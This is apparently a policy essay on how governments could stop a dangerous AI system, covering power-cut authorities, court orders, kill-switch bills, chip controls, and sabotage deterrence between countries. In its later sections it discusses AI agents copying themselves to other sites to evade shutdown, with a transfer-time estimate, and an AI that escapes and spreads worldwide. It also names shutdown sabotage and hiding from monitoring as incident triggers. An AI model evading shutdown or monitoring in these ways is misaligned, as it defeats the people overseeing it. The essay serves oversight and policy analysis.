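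The Energy Department's July 2026 order on backup generators came a little closer to a power cut, but it let the computers keep running. To use Section 202(c) against an AI system, the government would have to argue that the authority to direct deliveries of electricity includes the authority to stop deliveries to one customer. It would also have to show that the law covers an AI emergency. The law mentions "other causes" after its list of shortages, but courts often interpret such general phrases in light of the specific items before them.

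Section 215A, which Congress added in 2015, fits some cases better. If the President declares a grid security emergency, the Secretary of Energy can order measures to protect or restore the reliability of critical electric infrastructure. The law covers physical attacks, geomagnetic storms and malicious electronic acts that threaten the grid. If an AI system were attacking power plants from a known data center, the Secretary might be able to order that data center disconnected. This authority would be much harder to use against an AI system that was only extorting money from hospitals. It is also unclear whether a court would call an act "malicious" if no human had intended it.

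The President would have trouble acting without a statute. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. One statute does allow the President to close wire communication facilities, but only after proclaiming a state or threat of war. This power might help with the fifth step on the ladder.

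Some governors have broader powers. California's Emergency Services Act lets the governor commandeer private property after proclaiming a state of emergency, and lists cyberterrorism among the possible causes. The governor might use that law to take over a data center and turn it off. This is a possible exception to the conclusion that state officials could not act lawfully, though it would be a new use of the law and apply only in California.

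None of these laws clearly authorizes an official to disconnect a data center because of what its computers are doing. This supports Colgan and colleagues' conclusion, at least for the moderately dangerous system in their example. It is weaker evidence of what officials would do, because they might rely on a doubtful interpretation and defend it in court later, and a frightened utility might cooperate. But a plan that depends on either could fail if one company's lawyers ask for clearer authority.

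### Why a court order may be more realistic

If private companies don't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route to a shutdown is through the courts. The government could ask a federal judge for a temporary restraining order requiring the data center's operator to turn off particular equipment. In urgent cases, the judge can issue one without first hearing from the operator. Such an order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it. An operator who disobeyed it could be held in contempt of court.

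The government's action against Coreflood, a network of computers infected with malicious software, is a partial precedent. In 2011, the Justice Department obtained a restraining order that let it take over the network's control servers and send the infected computers a command to stop the software. The case shows that a court can authorize a technical intervention against a running program before a trial. But the department had time to prepare, and the program was controlled by human criminals, whom the department could sue even without knowing their names.

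Ordering the operator to cut the power has practical advantages over ordering the utility to do it. The operator knows where the batteries and generators are, which circuits supply the AI equipment and which other customers share the building. It can therefore shut down only the AI equipment, in an orderly way.

If the operator refused, a judge might be able to order the utility to help. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring a telephone company to help the FBI record the numbers suspects dialed. The Court noted that the company was a regulated utility with a duty to serve the public. An electric utility is in a similar position, but disconnecting a customer is much more disruptive than recording numbers. The government would still need a valid underlying order.

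A judge also needs a legal claim and evidence, and both could be hard to produce quickly. In Colgan and colleagues' example, nothing looks wrong in the deployer's logs, so investigators would have to trace the attacks back from the victims. The deployer may not have broken any law on purpose. The government could prepare by deciding which laws to rely on, drafting the documents and keeping a list of people at each data center who can act at night.

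### Texas's disconnection rule

Texas Senate Bill 6 already requires utilities to have a way to cut the grid supply to customers of 75 MW or more during load shedding. The rule covers customers who connect after December 31, 2025, and they cannot connect until the necessary equipment is in place. Critical industrial customers and critical natural gas facilities are exempt. The state's utility commission can lower the 75 MW threshold.

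The trigger is a shortage of electricity. During a winter storm in February 2021, ERCOT, which operates the grid for most of Texas, ordered utilities to shed as much as 20,000 MW, and millions of people lost power in freezing weather. Disconnecting data centers in such an emergency would leave more electricity for homes. Senate Bill 6 also provides for a milder measure during a grid emergency. Once ERCOT has used nearly all its other available reserves, it can have large customers with enough backup generation reduce their use or switch to their own generators.

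This equipment could also disconnect a data center because of a dangerous AI system, but Senate Bill 6 does not authorize ERCOT to use it for that purpose. Texas would need to add new grounds for disconnection and specify who can invoke them. The debate over large electricity users has mostly been about issues other than dangerous AI. For instance, *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (2026) deliberately covers only electricity use, prices and reliability.

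Even with a new trigger, the equipment could leave many AI systems running. It disconnects a site from the grid, but the backup generators that ERCOT values in a shortage could keep the computers on. Older sites don't have to install it. The 75 MW threshold is also far too high to cover many AI systems, since a site that size could hold about 75,000 H100-equivalents, hundreds of times as many as an operator needs to serve a large model.

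A more useful version would put a separate switch between the backup system and the AI racks. Opening it would cut both grid and generator power to the racks but leave other equipment on. Regulators could require this switch when a new site applies for a grid connection, since it is cheaper to install during construction. Senate Bill 6 is a model for attaching such a condition. At the federal level, the American think tank IFP (2026) has called for security standards in the rules for connecting large loads.

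A remotely controlled switch would also be a target for attackers. An attacker who gained control of many switches could disconnect several gigawatts at once, and the July 2026 event in Virginia showed that a sudden loss of data center load can make more sites disconnect. Requiring a person at the substation to operate the switch would reduce this risk but slow the response.

### The bills in Congress and California's order

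The 2026 proposals mostly concern the AI model, not the electricity supply. The most detailed is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, presents it as a way to throttle, suspend or shut down the most powerful AI systems.

Under the bill, a company would have to be able to stop its model from running and cut off users' access. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown only after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The definition includes unintended AI behavior that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. It also includes an AI sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding from monitoring or pursuing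 a goal that the developer or operator did not intend, so the Secretary could act before anyone was hurt.

The company would have to carry out the order as soon as practicable and preserve the model's parameters and operating records. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to appeal to a federal court, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. The department would then check compliance, possibly through an on-site inspection. The company could be fined up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order. At that rate, the fines would reach $500 million in 25 days, but a company that takes in $20 billion a year receives almost three times the maximum fine each day.

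The bill would probably not stop the agent in Colgan and colleagues' example. It covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing, and only companies that earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year. A mid-sized deployer would probably be too small. The original developer might be large enough, but it has no control over the adapted agent. The department can update these definitions by rule, so the bill could cover smaller companies later. To be covered, a company must also offer the technology to others, which could exclude a developer that uses its strongest model only internally.

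Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, probably S. 5417, would let AI companies decide whether to shut down their own models. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that advanced AI models sold in the United States would need a kill switch, but their developers, not the government, would be responsible for using it. The switch would help if a developer wanted to stop its model and lacked the means, but not if the developer was unwilling.

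Kennedy tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent on September 16, but Senator Rand Paul objected. The objection prevented the bill from passing without a vote, but did not defeat it. Paul said the requirement was too open-ended and could affect search engines and medical software, and he proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks. Kennedy replied that another study could cause more delay.

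McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, lists two more House bills from September. Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced one with the same name as Kennedy's bill. The other, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for controlling AI agents.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order on September 18 to speed up independent oversight of AI and "advance the creation of an AI kill switch", which did not yet exist. A governor's order can direct state agencies, but imposing a new duty on utilities or AI companies would generally require authority from an existing or new law. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and the next governor could withdraw the order.

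| Measure | Who decides | Who acts | What it would stop | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | ERCOT, during a power shortage | The utility | A site's grid supply | Law since 2025 |
| House AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | The AI company | A model or access to it | In committee in mid-September |
| Senate AI Emergency Button Act | The AI company | The AI company | A model | Blocked from fast passage on September 16 |
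| California's executive order | Depends on the switch that follows | State agencies first | Depends on the switch that follows | Issued on September 18 |

In *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, Stanciuc (2026) found no timetable for votes on the AI bills then before the Senate. In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote the next day that the chance to act before the November elections was essentially gone. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

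Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglecting how to stop it. The criticism applies only partly to the House bill, which requires companies to maintain a shutdown capability and lets inspectors check that they have obeyed an order. But the bill has no provisions on electricity and does not authorize the department to switch anything off itself. If a company refused, the department could fine it or ask the Attorney General to go to court.

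### Matching the shutdown to the incident

Leaving electricity out of a bill may be sensible if a narrower measure would work. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argue in *AI Kill Switches* that the right response depends on the incident. They compare responses to AI incidents with emergency shutdown systems at refineries and chemical plants, which halt a process when instruments detect a hazard. There are more places to intervene in an AI system, including the chips, the network, the model and the software through which it acts. Each has its own owner, who may not be the company that developed the AI.

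The intervention can be narrow or broad at any of these levels. Someone can disconnect one chip or a whole data center, and block one internet address or many. If a criminal is misusing a commercial AI service, the provider might only need to close an account or block an address. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its deployer noticing may require several broader measures at once. Broad measures disrupt more people, so Feldgoise and colleagues recommend the least disruptive combination that will stop the incident. Officials would also need to know where the incident comes from, who controls the relevant switch and how to confirm that the intervention worked.

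This is a good argument against making a grid cut the standard response, but a more precise cut requires information that officials may not have. In a fast-moving incident, they might have to choose between a broad cut now and a precise one several hours later. Identifying the circuits and their users before an emergency could help them make a precise cut sooner.

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, thinks that shutting down an AI in one place is "probably technically trivial" because "you literally unplug a cable" (quoted in Hall, *What even is an AI kill switch?*). He thinks a global shutdown would be almost impossible, but that local ones could be enough for the incidents seen so far. The larger obstacle is that a company has little incentive to use a switch, since a shutdown has operational costs and may help its competitors.

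Vermeer's argument supports a legal order, because refusing one carries a penalty. It also suggests a measure that the House bill lacks: legal protection for data center landlords who disconnect a tenant in good faith on a credible warning. Without it, a landlord who disconnects a tenant by mistake might have to pay damages. This protection could allow a faster shutdown than a court order, but it would make wrongful shutdowns more likely.

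Mark Nitzberg, of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests building the control into every data center chip. Each chip would stop unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. Unlike a grid cut, this would work even if the site had generators. But it would require new chips, and a fault in the messaging system could stop hospitals' computers along with the dangerous ones. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a mandatory kill switch could cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. The danger would be greatest with a central system that could stop most chips at once, and much smaller with a manual switch in one building.

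### Copies running elsewhere

A power cut stops only the computers at the site. A copy of the AI running in another building can continue, and it may have the same instructions and passwords. Colgan and colleagues therefore limit their argument to an agent that cannot quickly re-establish itself elsewhere. They say some agents already seem able to move rapidly to almost any device.

Copying a large model does not take long. A model with 405 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 810 gigabytes. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, the transfer takes

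$$\frac{810 \times 8\ \text{gigabits}}{10\ \text{gigabits per second}} = 648\ \text{seconds} \approx 11\ \text{minutes}$$

Even a judge who acted the same day would probably take longer than an AI agent would need to copy itself elsewhere. The agent would still need access to the model's files and enough chips there, and security limits on outgoing data could slow it down. If the model's parameters were already public, the agent would not have to copy them. It might only need to move its instructions, notes and passwords, which could fit in a much smaller file.

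An agent may also use computers in two places from the start. The program that gives it tasks and stores its notes can run on a rented server, while the model that produces its answers runs in another company's data center. Cutting power to the rented server would not stop a second program from using the same model. A power cut at the model's data center would interrupt every other customer there, and the program might switch to a different model.

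If there are several copies of the agent, the authorities have to stop every one. If there are ten, and the authorities have an independent 90% chance of finding and stopping each, the chance of stopping them all is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. Cutting off nine could still be worthwhile, because it would reduce the agent's computing capacity and give defenders more time. *Can't we just unplug it?* suggests that faster shutdowns of servers or data centers "may be a minor palliative" for a related problem, in which an AI's capabilities grow very rapidly.

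The operator can improve the odds of stopping the agent by unplugging the site's network cables before turning off the power. The agent can then no longer send out copies or receive instructions, even if the batteries keep its chips running for a few more minutes. Investigators can also save records from the computers' memory before the final shutdown. These steps do not affect copies that left earlier, some of which may be in other countries, where an American judge cannot order the local utility to disconnect them.

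## Stopping computing in another country

To stop a data center abroad, a government can seek an agreement with the other government, restrict the supply of chips, or sabotage the site, but it cannot order the local utility to cut the power.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known argument for threatening sabotage. It argues that the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate its rivals if it kept control of the AI and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Rivals would see either outcome as a threat to their survival, so they would sabotage the project before it succeeded. A government that expected this would have little reason to try to build superintelligence first.

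Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which it would almost certainly notice. Under MAIM, however, a rival has to act before an AI project succeeds, so it needs to know how far the project has progressed.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat is credible because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. The possible steps range from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, with physical attacks on data centers as a last resort. A site that draws hundreds of megawatts is hard to conceal and impossible to move. They argue that burying it would not help much, because construction would take several times as long, giving rivals years to interfere, and the site would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees.

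Some proposals aim to keep sabotage from turning into war. They recommend that governments state in advance which steps they might take, so that a rival does not mistake limited sabotage for the start of a larger attack. They also recommend building AI data centers far from cities, so that a physical attack would kill fewer people. Inspections could reassure rivals that a project is harmless, and governments might eventually share control of an off-switch.

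### What a rival can see

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries may not be able to observe each other's progress reliably enough for deterrence to work. The evidence on power and cooling supports this. Satellite images can show that a rival has built a 1,000 MW site, but a better algorithm would not change how the site looks or how much power it uses. Neither would AI systems taking over AI research from people, a step that Hendrycks and colleagues consider especially dangerous. AI agents run inference whether they are doing research or working for customers, so their power use probably would not show which they were doing.

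A rival could therefore notice a dangerous project too late, or attack an ordinary data center by mistake. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* makes the related criticism that MAIM relies on unclear red lines that nobody can monitor.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that capable countries would probably threaten to sabotage any project that seemed to endanger their survival, whether or not anyone managed these threats, and that the right measures could make the threats more stable. MIRI agrees that governments will act, but this only makes sabotage likely and does not show that the fear of it would deter anyone.

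A government that expects sabotage whatever it does gains nothing from restraint, and may hide its project instead. For deterrence to work, the government must be able to show rivals that it is holding back. Power and cooling are more useful for showing this than for detecting progress, because a government could let rivals confirm that a site is off or has not grown.

### How long sabotage would delay a project

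MIRI also doubts that sabotage could stop progress. A rough calculation shows how much a rival would have to destroy. If a country's computing capacity normally doubles every *T* months and an attack destroys a share *f* of it, the time needed to recover is about

$$\text{delay} \approx T \log_2\!\left(\frac{1}{1-f}\right)$$

If a country's total capacity doubled every ten months, the same rate as the record for a single site, losing 20% of it would set the country back about three months, losing half would set it back ten months, and losing 90% would set it back 33 months. This estimate assumes that the country can still buy chips and build at its usual pace. Better algorithms could shorten the delay. A rival that wanted to prevent superintelligence for decades would have to attack repeatedly.

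Stopping computing in another country would be harder if it were spread across many smaller sites. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that more efficient algorithms, better hardware and progress in distributed training will eventually make big data centers unnecessary, even for developing the most advanced AI. Threatening the big sites would then achieve little, for the same reason that a limit in megawatts becomes less effective over time.

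If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which *Against racing to AGI* calls "a dangerously unstable situation" because firing them could lead to nuclear war. This could happen even if no government set out to weaken deterrence, because AI companies already have good reasons to improve their security, such as preventing the theft of their models. Building data centers far from cities would reduce deaths from a missile attack, but a government might still treat an attack on its territory as an act of war.

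*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry more resilient instead of trying to win the AI race or slow it down. This would leave the United States less exposed to sabotage, but it would also weaken the threat of sabotage that is supposed to restrain the country under MAIM.

### Attacks on data centers in 2026

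Iran, Russia and Ukraine attacked data centers in 2026, in wars that were not about AI. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that drones directly hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates in early March, and that a strike near a third site, in Bahrain, damaged infrastructure there. The resulting outages affected banking and payments, according to Kahn (2026) in Fortune.

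Some of the losses were permanent. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* quotes AWS as saying in September that it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data" held only at two of the sites. Most customers had been able to resume work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

Legalov's *Падение "облаков". Дата-центры Украины и России под ударами* describes how Russia struck a series of Ukrainian data centers in late September. Ukraine had limited its exposure by keeping critical data on servers in allied European countries. Between October 8 and 11, Ukrainian drones hit three of the six data centers of Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine along with taxi, payment and cloud services. The Associated Press article *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) reports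 that Yandex had practiced for the loss of one data center but not three. Ukraine also hit sites belonging to the bank Sberbank and the social network VKontakte.

Yandex restored most key cloud services within days by using its other data centers. Its main services were working again by the end of October, according to *"Яндекс" восстановил доступ к 99,55% данных на "Диске"* (Karpenko, 2026). On November 10, Yandex announced that it had recovered 97.16% of its cloud customers' data and could not recover the rest (Meduza, *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data*, 2026). Customers who had turned on automatic backups lost nothing, according to *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (The Moscow Times, 2026). By December 2, Yandex had restored access to 99.99% of files on Yandex Disk, its file storage service, according to *«Яндекс» рассказал,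 как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (Vedomosti, 2026). All these figures come from Yandex.

The damage to AI development will probably last longer. The three data centers housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which run on Nvidia A100 chips that Russia cannot easily replace because of sanctions. Mikhail Klimarev, head of the Internet Protection Society, a Russian activist group, told the Associated Press that repairs might take more than a year or prove impossible. Yandex has not disclosed what happened to the chips, so this is an informed guess based partly on satellite images of the damage.

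Ordinary services recovered faster because they could run on other computers, but their users still bore much of the immediate harm. People could not pay for things or reach their taxi drivers, and some courts reportedly postponed hearings. An attacker that wanted only to stop AI training would still have caused this harm, because at least two of the Yandex sites did both AI and everyday cloud work. Building such sites far from cities would not have protected these users.

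The setback would also be smaller for a richer country. Yandex had only three supercomputers and little hope of buying more, while American companies have dozens of large AI sites and can order the newest chips.

The attacks also gave Yandex a reason to hide the locations of its data centers. Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* reports that the company has since opened data centers at undisclosed locations. If an AI developer did the same, the first attack would make later monitoring harder.

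The fighting is weak evidence about the risk of escalation. Ukraine attacked data centers in Russia, a nuclear-armed country, without provoking a nuclear response, but the two countries had been at war for years and Yandex was not close to building superintelligence. The United States or China might react very differently to a peacetime attack on its most important AI project.

### When the AI is everywhere

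Sabotaging a data center only makes sense if the attacker knows which one to stop. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, considers an AI system that has escaped human control, spread around the world and become an imminent, catastrophic threat. It assesses three measures that the United States might be able to take alone, at short notice and with global effect. It leaves out local power cuts. It also leaves out physical attacks on power plants or data centers because they would be hard to carry out on a global scale.

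The most extreme measure is to explode nuclear weapons in space, which would send out electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that strong effects from one explosion would cover about 100,000 square kilometers, so reaching even a tenth of the world's land would take around 150 explosions. Nobody can know in advance how well this would work, because buildings shield their equipment, and large computing facilities may be particularly well shielded. The pulses could also cripple electricity grids, so a data center whose computers survived might keep running on backup power while nearby homes had no electricity. Other nuclear powers would probably take the explosions for a first strike.

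Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and to coordinate its copies. But the network has more than 1,500 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables, and Vermeer considers it impossible to physically disconnect all of it in time. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from the computers it had reached, and organize this without the internet. The shutdown would also harm financial systems, emergency services and infrastructure.

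The third measure is to release other AI programs that compete with the escaped system for computing resources or hunt it down. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work than the other two, but no such programs exist. People might also be unable to control a program independent enough to win.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable. The RAND study is a preliminary analysis of published work, without any tests of its own. Its most practical finding is that governments should coordinate before a crisis so that many of them can act quickly on their own territory. If they know where the AI is running, cutting power to a group of data centers or a region would probably be better than using an electromagnetic pulse.

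### Measures that depend on agreement

Cutting power locally in many countries requires many governments to cooperate, and some may want to keep their own data centers running. Agreed measures differ in how well they would work if a government refused to cooperate.

Limits on chip supply depend least on the consent of the government they restrict. Sanctions now make it hard for Yandex to replace its chips, for example, even though Russia never agreed to them. But such limits work slowly, because a country can keep using the chips it has. Smuggling and domestic chipmaking weaken them further, as they have in China. The limits also do little to restrain the governments that control the supply, which could keep equipping their own data centers.

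A jointly controlled switch could work much faster, depending on the rule for using it. If both governments had to agree to a shutdown, either could prevent one. If each could order a shutdown alone, each could interrupt the other's economy, and mistaken shutdowns would be more likely. If each government had a 5% chance per year of ordering a shutdown in error, the chance of at least one would be about 10%. A third option is to apply Nitzberg's idea of chips that need regular permission to run, and require that permission from both governments. Either could then stop the site by refusing.

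Whatever the rule, the host government has the engineers to bypass the switch and the police to keep foreigners out. The switch would then work mainly as an alarm, provided the other side could detect the bypass. Putting shared computers in a third country would make them harder for either party to take over, but that country would have to be safe, and the attacks on AWS show that a host country can be drawn into someone else's war.

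A mutual halt has the same weakness, since a government that wants to resume can reconnect its chips. The other governments would get a warning if they had inspectors or instruments at the sites. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their draft treaty this warning would be short if the chips were still in place. The other governments could use the time to negotiate, cut off the supply of new chips or restart their own sites. They could also threaten sabotage, with better justification than under MAIM alone, because power returning to a site that should be off is much clearer evidence than a guess about a rival's progress.
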